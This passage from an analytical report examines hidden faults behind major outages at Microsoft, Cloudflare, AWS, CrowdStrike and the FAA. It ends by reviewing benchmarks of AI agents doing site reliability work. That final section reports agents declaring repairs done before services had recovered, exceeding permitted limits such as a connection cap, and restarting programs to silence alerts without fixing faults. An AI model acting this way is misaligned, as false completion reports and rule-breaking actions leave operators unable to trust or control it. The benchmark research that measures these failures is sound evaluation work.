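The servers then had to reload their configuration data, which took about four hours according to the blog. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), the notice for Microsoft 365 customers, lists the disruption as lasting from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 the next morning, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. Microsoft blocked customers from changing their Front Door settings until 5 November while it added safeguards.

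Advania's *Azure Front Door*, a summary by an IT services company, lists Microsoft's main fixes. Microsoft now blocks incompatible configurations at the earliest stage and tests configurations across control-plane versions. Servers keep using the last good configuration if a new one causes trouble. A further check, which Microsoft named "Food Taster" and planned to have ready by January 2026, tries every change before it reaches live traffic. It can catch a delayed fault only if Microsoft runs it long enough for the fault to appear.

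Microsoft also wants Front Door to return to a good configuration automatically within about ten minutes, and to isolate each customer so that one customer's settings cannot crash servers that others use. Isolation would help even when testing misses a fault.

Front Door had failed three weeks earlier. According to the timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), engineers started a clean-up operation at 07:30 UTC on 9 October, and customers began to have trouble 20 minutes later. The trouble grew for about an hour and a half, and the outage lasted until 16:00. Microsoft traced the crashes to a data-plane bug it had already identified, but the engineers evidently did not expect the clean-up to trigger it.

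A person or agent changing a customer's settings on 29 October would have had almost no warning. The system accepted the change and reported that the servers were healthy. To suspect trouble, they would have had to know that two versions of the control plane were in use and might produce data that didn't match, which customers can't see.

### November 2026: a traffic move, not a faulty setting

A change in traffic, not a faulty setting, triggered the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026. An automatic system moved traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto servers that also handled Exchange Online, and the added load helped to expose a latent fault in the servers' software.

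These servers are gateways, which accept connections from users' apps and pass them to the right service. Microsoft 365 has two separate gateway systems, built differently so that one fault is less likely to disable both, and many services can switch between them. Microsoft called the two systems "independent and heterogeneous" in a statement to customers quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026).

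IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Exchange Online and the services that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November. It also reports that hundreds of British hospitals and doctors' practices had trouble, with some cancelling operations and some staff going back to paper records. Courts in Singapore and the Philippines also had problems, as did some features of AI companies' products. One consultancy put the losses at about $7 billion, a figure that outsiders can't easily check.

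### A repair that worked worst on the best machines

A fix that Microsoft had written for the gateways introduced the fault. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the business, told customers that the company had released the fix gradually over several weeks from July, and that it had then run everywhere for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes his account at length.

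Under certain loads, the new code caused lock contention in a Windows process that handles incoming connections. Many parts of the program were waiting for a lock that, like the locks in AWS's DNS automation, only one part can hold at a time.

Adding processor cores, which work in parallel, can make this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that each connection takes 10 milliseconds of work and must hold the lock for 1 of those milliseconds. The lock can then serve at most 1,000 connections a second, however many cores the machine has. A machine with 8 cores can handle about 800 connections a second, so it never reaches that limit. A machine with 32 cores could otherwise handle 3,200, but the lock limits it to 1,000. If the operator sends the larger machine four times as much traffic because it has four times as many cores, connections pile up. Waiting connections occupy memory, and they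 may also use processor time repeatedly checking whether the lock is free.

Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, and a different mix of traffic from what the gateways handled in November. A machine with few cores cannot produce enough simultaneous work to exhaust a lock, so the fault could not appear at the loads tested. Testing on weaker hardware is normally the cautious choice, since a program that runs well on a slow machine should run well on a fast one, but this does not hold for locks. CrowdStrike's tests similarly missed a fault because they never read the missing field.

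### Ordinary conditions that did harm only together

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, lists three conditions that triggered the defect: capacity out of service for planned maintenance, the shift of Teams traffic, and peak traffic in North America. Microsoft wrote that even together these were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

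The capacity reduction was nearly 14%. In his post of 16 November, Lamanna had attributed it to "an unrelated issue from the previous day". According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, the final report instead attributes it to Microsoft's routine installation of the latest version of the service. The difference matters because an operator can see a planned reduction in a schedule and postpone it.

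To see how these conditions combine, suppose there are 100 gateway servers that can each carry 100 units of traffic, but the defect makes a server fail above 75. All the figures are invented except the 14 missing servers.

| Situation | Total traffic | Working servers | Traffic per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily peak alone | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Daily peak with Teams | 6,600 | 100 | 66 |
| Daily peak with 14 servers out | 6,000 | 86 | 70 |
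| Quiet hours with Teams and 14 servers out | 3,600 | 86 | 42 |
| Daily peak with Teams and 14 servers out | 6,600 | 86 | 77 |

Only the last combination exceeds 75. It is still well below 100, which the operator believes is each server's capacity, so a planner adding up these numbers would see nothing wrong.

With the defect on every gateway, Microsoft was likely to meet a combination like this sooner or later. Operators do maintenance all the time, the gateways exist partly so that services can switch between them, and North American traffic peaks every working day. The exact date was a matter of chance, so Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) is only partly right to treat the combination as very bad luck.

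The gateway fault was delayed in a different way from the one at Front Door. Background clean-up runs after a fairly predictable time, so monitoring for longer would find a fault in it. The gateway code could have run for another year without trouble if the load that triggered the fault had not arrived. Microsoft's three months of healthy service were evidence only that the code worked under the loads that occurred in those months.

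### From one overloaded server to four fifths of them

A routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and the system automatically switched them to the other gateway at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, the evening of 11 November in the United States. No further problem appeared for about 15 hours, until the American working day was well under way.

Then gateway servers began to stop responding. Microsoft's traffic management sent their connections to the servers that were still working, which is the right response when a few machines break. In the model, if ten of the 86 servers fail, the others carry 87 units each instead of 77, and they fail too. When half have failed, each remaining server faces 153 units, more than even a server without the fault could handle. The design relied on the remaining servers being healthy, as Facebook's DNS rule had in 2021.

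Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026) explains that Microsoft divides its gateways into thousands of capacity units, grouped by region, so that a failure in one region does not spread to others. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that a separate issue kept this isolation from working. Once the North American servers were exhausted, their traffic moved to other regions and overloaded those as well.

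Lamanna wrote that the defect spread across the fleet in less than two hours and left more than 80% of the servers unresponsive at the worst point. According to IBTimes UK, the final report applies that percentage only to North American servers. The later figure is probably more careful, but it does not show how many servers failed elsewhere.

Broken barriers are hard to notice because barriers do nothing on a normal day. Microsoft could have discovered that these did not work by deliberately overloading one region, but because of this defect, the drill might have caused the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. A drill on a small, separate group of gateways would have been safer.

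### Looking for a recent change

Microsoft's engineers first blamed unusually high load in several regions. They later concluded that the cause was missing servers, which were failing their automatic health checks. IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat* reports that Microsoft found no recent change clearly linked to the start of the outage, though it was examining a few configuration updates. Reviewing recent changes, normally the quickest way to find a cause, could not lead directly to code that had been running since July.

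Most of the timeline comes from two accounts of Microsoft's reports. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives times in UTC. IT Masters Mag's *Reporte caída de Microsoft 365* (2026) mostly uses Mexico City time, which the table converts.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
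| 16:03 | Microsoft's monitoring detects a rise in connection problems |
| 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 19:20 | Engineers conclude that missing servers, not extra traffic, are the problem |
| 13 November, 00:30 | They trace the failures to the way servers set up connections |
| 07:20 | An update reverses the July change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | Microsoft considers the outage over |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

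The engineers took more than eight hours to reach the connection-handling code and almost seven more to install the repair on some of the servers. By their own account, they coordinated poorly. In a memo seen by Reuters, Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, described a "fog of war" and diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. IBTimes UK reports that staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats.

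### Why rollback was no quick remedy

Rollback tools work best on recent changes. Returning a server to its state before the fix, three months earlier, would also have removed everything Microsoft had installed since. Every version from those months contained the defect, so going back one or two would not have helped. Mynavi News reports that Lamanna also said feature flags could not quickly reverse a defect this old. The engineers instead wrote an update that returned only the faulty code to its earlier form.

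Restarting servers without the update did not work. Each one came back to a backlog of waiting connections, stopped responding again and shifted its load to other servers. This was a retry surge like those at Google and AWS in 2025, except that the original fault was still present and needed less load than usual to reappear. Microsoft's automatic recovery tools could not handle a failure on this scale.

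El Cronista lists five steps for repairing each server. Engineers took it out of service, restarted it from its failed state, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. They repaired the servers in groups so that enough would be ready to carry the traffic when it came back.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner because they could move to the other gateway. Exchange Online could not, which Microsoft attributed to the service's scale, so its users had to wait for the faulty gateway to be repaired. Microsoft extended the time its servers keep trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours, and found that no business messages were permanently lost.

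### What Microsoft plans to change

Microsoft gave the repair work its highest priority under the name "Code Red". It plans to divide gateway capacity into smaller separate groups, change how Teams behaves after a failure, and add load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some connections so that it can finish the others. These measures limit the damage from a hidden fault, whatever it turns out to be, but they do not find the next one. Windows Central therefore goes too far in concluding that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes its list.

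The company also wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. On 12 November its engineers needed three hours just to rule out a traffic spike. Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, set a separate goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection. In another recent incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server.

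The faster schedule leaves only an hour for delayed effects to appear, even less time than in these two outages. At Front Door, the stages were too short to reveal the fault, and several weeks of staged release did not reveal the fault on the gateways. A fix released this quickly would therefore need stronger protection elsewhere, such as barriers between regions that engineers have tested.

### What an agent moving the Teams traffic could have checked

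The system made the Teams move automatically. An agent responsible for the decision would have faced a clear problem with a standard fix, because Teams users could not connect reliably and a second gateway was running with spare capacity. Doing nothing would have prolonged the harm to those users.

The agent could have found two of the three conditions in a few minutes. It could have learned from a maintenance schedule or a count of active servers that 14% of the gateway was out, and from traffic records when the American peak would come and roughly how high it would be. It could then have added the Teams traffic and compared the total with the gateway's capacity. Microsoft says there was enough room, so this sensible calculation would have supported the move.

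The capacity figure was the weak point. The agent could have asked which machines and mix of traffic the load tests had used, and whether the gateway had carried Teams and Exchange together at a daily peak since its connection-handling code last changed. The July fix should have been on the list of changes. If the answers were "mostly older machines" and "never", the agent would have had a good reason for caution but no evidence of a defect. Teams users could not have waited for a full test on one of the newest machines.

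The agent could have made the move and still been cautious, because it would have had about 15 hours before the trouble began. In that time it could have asked the maintenance team to return the missing servers before the American morning, moved Teams back once the routing fault was over, or run the test on a newer machine. Any of these might have prevented the outage, though Microsoft has not said which of the conditions were necessary to trigger the defect.

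Each step looked safe given the information available to the person or program that took it. The July fix had passed its tests and staged rollout, the maintenance left enough capacity, and the Teams move used a route built for the purpose. An agent checking these steps one at a time would probably have approved them all. To catch the problem, it would have had to consider the whole gateway at the hour of its heaviest load, long after its own task appeared to have succeeded.

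Watching the gateway closely that afternoon would have helped only a little, because Microsoft's monitoring detected the connection problems just 17 minutes before the outage began. Once servers were failing in large numbers, the agent could no longer have repaired the damage by reversing its action. Microsoft Teams returned to the other gateway and recovered, but Exchange Online stayed down until engineers had updated and restarted its servers.

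## What was hidden in each case, and which checks could have shown it

The faulty code on Microsoft's gateways had passed its tests and run for three months before it failed. In all eleven outages described so far, a test, a tool or a long run of earlier successes made the change look safe.

| Outage | Change | What was hidden | What suggested it was safe | How fast it spread | What delayed recovery |
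|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Removing a few servers, with one wrong input | The command also took servers that S3 could not run without | Years of safe use of the same procedure | AWS did not say | Restarting the index and checking its data |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | A firewall rule | A very slow pattern and a missing processor guard | Tests of which requests the rule matched | Worldwide in seconds | Finding the cause; locked-out staff |
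| Facebook, 2021 | A command to assess capacity | The command could take down the whole backbone | An audit tool with a bug | Whole backbone at once | No remote access; strict security at the sites |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A file of detection rules | The sensor supplied 20 values for 21 fields | The validator and four earlier updates | No stages; withdrawn after 78 minutes | Repairing computers one by one |
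| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | Code that could not handle blanks | Two weeks of staged release | Every region in seconds | Restarting tasks overloaded a database |
| AWS, October 2025 | Automatic updates to DNS records | Two workers could act in a harmful order | A check that each plan was new | One region's main endpoint, at once | Repair by hand; a backlog in EC2 |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | A customer's configuration | Data that crashed servers some time later | Health checks at every stage | Through every stage before the crashes | Repairing and reloading the saved copy |
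| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database permission | A query without a filter and a limit of 200 features | A gradual rollout | Permission slowly, bad file worldwide | Suspicion of an attack |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a test rule | Code that failed when it skipped this type of rule | Many earlier uses of the switch | Worldwide in seconds | Little; it lasted 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | An automatic clean-up job | An empty value meant "all" | Tests of the steps customers take | Block by block for 50 minutes | Restoring lost settings |
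| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Moving Teams traffic | A lock that failed under heavy load | Load tests and three months of use | Across the servers in under two hours | Updating and restarting every server |

The problem that started an outage was usually separate from the one that prolonged it. The S3 outage began with a wrong input and lasted longer because the index was slow to restart. The Cloudflare outage involved a missing filter and lasted longer because engineers suspected an attack. Most of these operators therefore lacked at least two pieces of knowledge, which they would have had to find in different ways.

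### Faults that were there to read

In seven of the outages, someone could have found the fault just by reading code, settings or records. These were the S3 outage, CrowdStrike's, Google's and all four of Cloudflare's. CrowdStrike's engineers would have had to compare two counts. Cloudflare's would have had to notice a missing filter and a limit in November 2025, and a service's rule for empty values in February 2026. At S3, someone would have had to compare the list of servers the command would remove with the minimum each subsystem needed.

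In most of these seven cases, the fault was a mismatch between two things that each looked reasonable. A query that returns duplicate rows usually does no harm, and neither does a limit of 200 on a list of 60. Only someone who knew about both could see the danger. Different teams were often responsible for the two, so a fault that was easy to understand once pointed out could be very hard to find.

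### Faults that needed real conditions

Other faults appear only when a change runs for long enough on the actual machines with live traffic. The problem with Microsoft's lock appeared only with many processor cores and a heavy load. Front Door's servers crashed only when a later process handled the data, although this explanation rests largely on a personal blog.

The race condition between two AWS DNS workers may not belong in this group. Ordinary tests would almost never have shown it, but it was visible in the code, where AWS's AI assistant found it after the outage.

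### Weaknesses that only a total failure exposes

Normal operation provides almost no evidence of how a system behaves when all of it is down. The problems hidden for this reason include the S3 index's long restart time, the many restarting tasks that overloaded Google's database in Iowa, the backlog that stalled EC2 after DynamoDB returned, and the failure of the barriers between Microsoft's regions. Each made an outage longer or more widespread after something else had started it.

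Facebook's outage is the hardest to classify. Without details of the command and the audit tool's bug, outsiders can't tell whether anyone could have found the fault beforehand by inspection. The causes of the long delay are clearer. The emergency network failed along with the normal one, and the DNS servers followed a rule that worked only while some other site was healthy. Inspection could have revealed that rule, but its worst effect required the whole backbone to fail, so the outage fits best here.

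### What each safeguard covers

A staged rollout works even when nobody understands the fault, provided that the harm shows quickly. It would probably have stopped five of the seven outages with readable faults, all except S3 and the February clean-up job. But operators have to stage whatever causes the harm. Google staged the code but sent the policy everywhere, and Cloudflare staged the permission change but sent the resulting bad file worldwide. If a fault appears only under real operating conditions, a staged rollout helps only if those conditions arise while engineers are watching the first machines.

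Validation catches faults that can be seen by reading the change, and almost nothing else. It could have caught Google's blank fields, the file with too many features and the empty value in the clean-up job, but only if the validator compared each change with the program that would receive it. CrowdStrike's validator instead compared its rules with a definition file that was wrong.

A capacity floor, like the one AWS added after the S3 outage, stops an operation that would remove too much capacity, whatever the reason. A similar rule that an endpoint must always keep some addresses would probably have stopped the DNS clean-up in October 2025. A floor does not help when machines fail by themselves, as Microsoft's gateways did.

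Separate emergency access shortens outages in which operators have lost access to their own systems, but it neither reveals nor prevents faults. Loss of access was decisive at Facebook and delayed Cloudflare by about five minutes in 2019. Emergency access would have changed little at CrowdStrike, whose engineers could still reach their own systems. Operators can confirm that an emergency route is independent only by cutting off the normal one.

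Dependency maps, which record what each program uses, would have helped in only some of these outages. In most of them, the operators knew which program would receive the change but not how that program would behave. CrowdStrike knew that the sensor read the rules, and Google knew that Service Control read the policies. A map would have been most useful in November 2025, when the engineers changing a database permission had no reason to think of the bot filter. It would also have shown what else relied on the servers the S3 command removed.

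Of these safeguards, only full-scale drills directly test how a system behaves when all of it fails. They are also the most dangerous, because a drill on the S3 index or Microsoft's gateways could have caused an outage. Operators can test parts instead, as Meta does when it starts a service with access only to what it is supposed to need. Such tests reveal dependencies that operators missed, but not how long a full restart takes or what happens when everything restarts together.

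### Could anyone have foreseen them?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that unforeseen accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Parts of an interactively complex system affect one another in ways its designers did not plan. When a system is also tightly coupled, failures spread quickly from one part to others, leaving little time to step in. He also warned that safety devices add parts and therefore new ways to fail. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain latent faults, that disasters need several of them to combine, and that people who know the outcome think the warning signs were clearer than they were.

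Others answer that most large outages come from ordinary programming mistakes with well-known remedies, such as checking that data has the expected size before a program uses it (a bounds check). Google made a similar claim for feature flags after its own outage. Fred Cohen, the consultant who called Facebook negligent, told Communications of the ACM that "no single act should have this level of consequence".

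The named remedies would have prevented fewer of these outages than their supporters suggest. Checking data before use would have prevented the crashes at CrowdStrike and Google, and Cloudflare's in December 2025. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, the program checked the file's length but stopped when it found the file too long, so it also needed an instruction to keep using the old file. With that instruction, checking data would have prevented four of the eleven outages. Feature flags would have helped in fewer cases, because turning on a flag would not by itself have run Google's faulty code, and most of the other changes involved no new feature to switch on.

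In hindsight, each of these outages has an easy remedy, assuming Facebook's bug was fixable, but nearly all the remedies are different. Before July 2024, a CrowdStrike engineer would have needed a reason to count the fields in one type of rule rather than check any of the sensor's other assumptions. This supports Cook's warning about hindsight.

Perrow's theory fits some cases much better than others. AWS's DNS failure required five mechanisms to interact, and Microsoft's gateways failed when three ordinary conditions coincided, but CrowdStrike's mismatch was a plain programming error that one test with real data would have found. His warning about safety devices holds up well. Facebook's rule for withdrawing DNS routes, AWS's spare workers, Cloudflare's kill switch and automatic clean-up job, and Microsoft's switch between gateways were all meant to make the system more reliable, and each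 helped to cause or spread an outage.

Operators can often limit a fault they have not foreseen. Trying each change in one place for several minutes first would probably have contained five of the eleven outages (Cloudflare's in 2019 and its two in late 2025, CrowdStrike's and Google's). A limit on how much one operation may remove would probably have contained four more (S3, Facebook, AWS in October 2025 and Cloudflare in February 2026), though for Facebook this depends on details the company has not published. Both measures loosen what Perrow called tight coupling, so the two camps differ less in their practical advice than in their theories. In Microsoft's two outages, the faults got through even though Front Door and the gateway fix both had staged releases.

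### What larger samples show

Surveys give a rough idea of how common such failures are. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) includes an early-2026 survey of operators by Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data-centre operators. Asked for the most common cause of their IT service outages over three years, 23% of 403 respondents named networks, slightly more than named power.

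The survey asked respondents who had had serious outages to name up to three causes for each kind of outage. For network outages, configuration or change management was the most common answer, named by 41% of 122 respondents, down nine points from a year earlier. For outages of IT systems and software, 51% of 74 respondents named it, while 53% named faults in software or firmware. Because configuration used to lead this second list, Donnellan and colleagues see a shift away from operators' errors, but a difference of one or two respondents is weak evidence for that. The two causes can also occur together, as in Google's outage, which needed both a bad policy and a bug.

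In Uptime's 2025 survey, 87% of 98 respondents who had suffered an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration would have avoided it. This seems to support the view that outages are preventable, but the respondents were judging in hindsight and mostly describing data-centre failures, of which power problems caused the largest share. In the 2026 survey, only 39% of 310 respondents said that their risk assessments covered systemic risk from other companies.

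*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) uses news reports and public post-mortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Upgrades were the most common known cause, at 16%, and configuration accounted for 10%. The public reports gave no cause for more than half of the outages. Spare equipment often failed to prevent these outages because part of the recovery process was broken, such as failure detection or the code that switches to a backup.

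*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used open-source data systems. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled an error and then handled it badly, as Cloudflare's proxy did with the long file. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have found the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. This is good evidence for simple testing of programs, but the study covered software that researchers could run on a few machines, so we can learn little from it about restarting a whole region.

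### What famous cases and post-mortems leave out

Some large outages have little to do with configuration. Of the ten severe outages in 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list, four had software or configuration causes, three were ransomware attacks, two were fires and one was a cooling failure. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Middle East.

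The categories overlap. In October 2026 a broken underground cable cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, and some services had trouble for about six hours. Google also blamed a misconfiguration in the logic of its power controls, which did not check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker. If outages were sorted by cause, this one would be listed under power, but it also involved a configuration fault that did harm only when the power failed.

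Uptime rates the accuracy of public outage reports as "poor". Its list of these reports over-represents large services that the public uses and countries with open media. Uptime also keeps a confidential database of detailed incident reports from its members, mostly about near misses, but leaves the near misses out of its analysis. The public record therefore includes harmful changes that got past a staged rollout but very few that a staged rollout stopped, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how often any safeguard works.

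Operators also choose what to publish. Cloudflare accounts for four of the eleven cases above partly because it describes its mistakes in unusual detail, while Facebook published only one short report. A company that expects lawsuits has reason to be careful about what it admits. Post-mortems are usually most precise about the faults the company has already fixed, and vaguer about why people did not notice them.

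### An independent investigation: the air traffic network in 2009

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, relies on a telecommunications network that its contractor Harris, now L3Harris, owns and operates. On 19 November 2009, a router replacement disrupted the network and delayed 820 flights. The first explanations were wrong or incomplete. *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* (Preimesberger, 2009) placed the fault in Salt Lake City, and IEEE Spectrum's *US Air Traffic Control System Outage Last Month Helped Along By Human Error* reported a preliminary finding that a faulty circuit board was the cause.

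Seven months after the outage, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2010) traced it to Los Angeles, where a Harris engineer had set up a temporary router incorrectly on 21 October. Normal routes resumed after the work and hid the error for four weeks. Then an engineer replaced the router, copied the faulty settings to the new one and left out a line containing the word "no" that would have corrected them. When the link came back, the network sent its traffic the wrong way. The work should have affected 21 facilities but affected 129.

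An automatic alarm should have reported overloaded routers, but a filter meant to block alarms from one router at a test centre had blocked them from every router. Both errors were visible in the settings, but nobody had reason to check the alarm filter until an overload produced no alarm. The inspector general also found that the FAA had not known about its contractor's mistakes. A seven-member review panel, appointed by the FAA's head and including three FAA officials, recommended automated tools for changing network devices and a way to assess an outage's overall effect on air traffic, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA accepts FTI outage review panel recommendations* (2010).

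### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped almost all departures in the United States after trouble on the same network. FedScoop's *FAA, FBI investigating router responsible for nationwide ground stop* reported that the stop lasted nearly four hours and 40 minutes. The stop disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

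The preliminary findings describe what happened better than they explain why. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre and installed a new Juniper device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reported that initial findings pointed to a flood of data from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced a router three weeks earlier. The flood reached 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and made radio and radar feeds unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites. L3Harris or the FAA then turned off a broadcasting function on the other new devices as a precaution.

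The companies and officials disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded that L3Harris had enabled the broadcasting feature on devices at the edge of the network, where it did not belong, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it. Its chief executive called the feature unnecessary for this use, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.

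Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a misconfigured router had caused a loop of data. FAA head Bryan Bedford had testified a day earlier that the fibre line was faulty and the technician did not know. The technician had trouble configuring the device and "forced it through", and the flood of data then began on a backup copper line, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. These explanations could all be partly true. Each company has blamed something outside its own work, and Duffy and Bedford were asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. On 2 December Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

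The group this hidden fault belongs to depends on whose explanation is right. If Cisco's is, the fault was visible in the device's settings. If the fault came from an incompatibility or a damaged line, it would have appeared only under real conditions, though a test with both makes of router might have shown the incompatibility.

Whatever the answer, this case resembles the cloud outages. The work was routine, and technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). Duffy said his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on air traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* reports that the trouble first became apparent at a control centre in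 Indianapolis, and hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace it to Arkansas.

One difference is that the FAA could stop flights safely. Aircraft already in the air landed while the others stayed on the ground. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reported that the FAA also ordered a nationwide ground stop in January 2023, after contractors deleted files while synchronising a live database of flight hazards with its backup. Two of the three nationwide ground stops since 2001 therefore followed routine work on a computer system.

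Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again". In 2010 the inspector general likewise found that the FAA had ruled out a repeat of the 2009 failure, because the temporary routers were gone. But the inspector general also warned that moving more services to fibre still risked serious outages. The 2026 failure involved a different device and happened during a move from copper to fibre.

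## What is known about AI agents foreseeing such effects

Researchers have mostly measured how well AI agents repair systems that have already failed, rather than whether they can foresee harm before making a change. A few have begun to test prediction, but with program code, database queries or business decisions, not settings on live infrastructure.

### Tests of repair after a failure

Researchers test AI agents on site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. They start a copy of a working application, break it on purpose, and give the agent a limited time to find and repair the fault. The application usually runs on Kubernetes, which spreads programs across many machines and restarts those that fail.

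*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) criticises two early test suites, ITBench and Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab, for mostly putting a single fault into an otherwise quiet system. A program that keeps restarting parts of the application can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because restarting silences the alert without fixing the fault.

Clark and colleagues built their own suite, SREGym, to avoid such shortcuts. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on many overlapping faults, and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) added stricter checks on each repair.

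| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon | Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 90 separate problems | About 60 overlapping faults per run | 20 tasks |
| What the agent sees | Performance figures, logs, records of requests, state of the system | The same, plus alerts and source code | Performance figures and logs; source code in some tasks |
| What it may do | Run any Kubernetes command | Restart programs, roll back, change settings, patch code | Make only the changes the task permits |
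| What counts as success | A correct diagnosis and a healthy system | Part credit for grouping alerts, finding the cause and repairing it | A service that stays healthy under traffic, with no forbidden changes |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Best result | 60.7% | 41.3 out of 100 | 64.3% |

Results cannot be compared across suites because each uses its own faults and rules. But they show that agents still fail often, even with the strongest models of late 2026.

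In SREGym, the best agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate fell from 60.7% to 53.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, such as programs that briefly stopped and restarted. All the agents tended to treat the first oddity they found as the cause. On 13 problems unlike those in the older suites, Claude Code's success rate instead rose from 28% to 49% with the disturbances, so results from such a small group are only a rough guide.

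When agents in SREGym misdiagnosed a failure, they still fixed the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and conditions. They did so by matching a symptom to a common remedy or by trying fixes until one worked. Success at repair therefore overstates how well agents understand a system. An agent deciding whether to make a change has to judge its effects without first seeing a failed attempt.

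Incident-Arena gives a better idea of how agents judge the effects of their own actions. The agent carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 runs, but 672 of them still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered, such as when a backlog was still draining. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes after it had already fixed the problem. Some agents, for example, raised a connection limit to the right level and then past the permitted maximum.

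Letting models reason longer before acting helped little. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could be due to chance, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

SRE-Marathon's scores were low partly because it did not use the strongest models and its agents faced about six active faults at a time. The best-scoring agent grouped alerts with fixed rules and called a language model only once each time it ran. A set of rules with no language model came second overall. With Kimi K2.5, four methods left users with 24% to 51% more degraded traffic than if no agent had acted, but the same methods reduced it with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, so chance may explain part of the difference.

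### One fault from start to finish

Tian and colleagues describe a fault in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made of 11 services. The fault was a bad image tag, the label that specifies which packaged version of a program Kubernetes should run. The correct repair was to roll back to the previous version.

The test software introduced the fault in the checkout service 62 minutes into the run, while four other faults were active, and did not notify the agent. The agent started afresh every two minutes with the full history of alerts and its own saved notes, and had to work out which alerts belonged together.

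Keep-agent grouped the relevant alerts, identified the checkout service and the bad tag, and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service was healthy again by minute 70. A repair counts only if it works before the test software removes the fault, which was due at minute 72, so Keep-agent earned full credit.

In another run, Claude Code, which the researchers had paired with other companies' models, faced the same type of fault in a different shop. It identified the right service but first tried two useless settings changes and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It rolled back only two minutes before the software removed the fault, which left the service too little time to recover.

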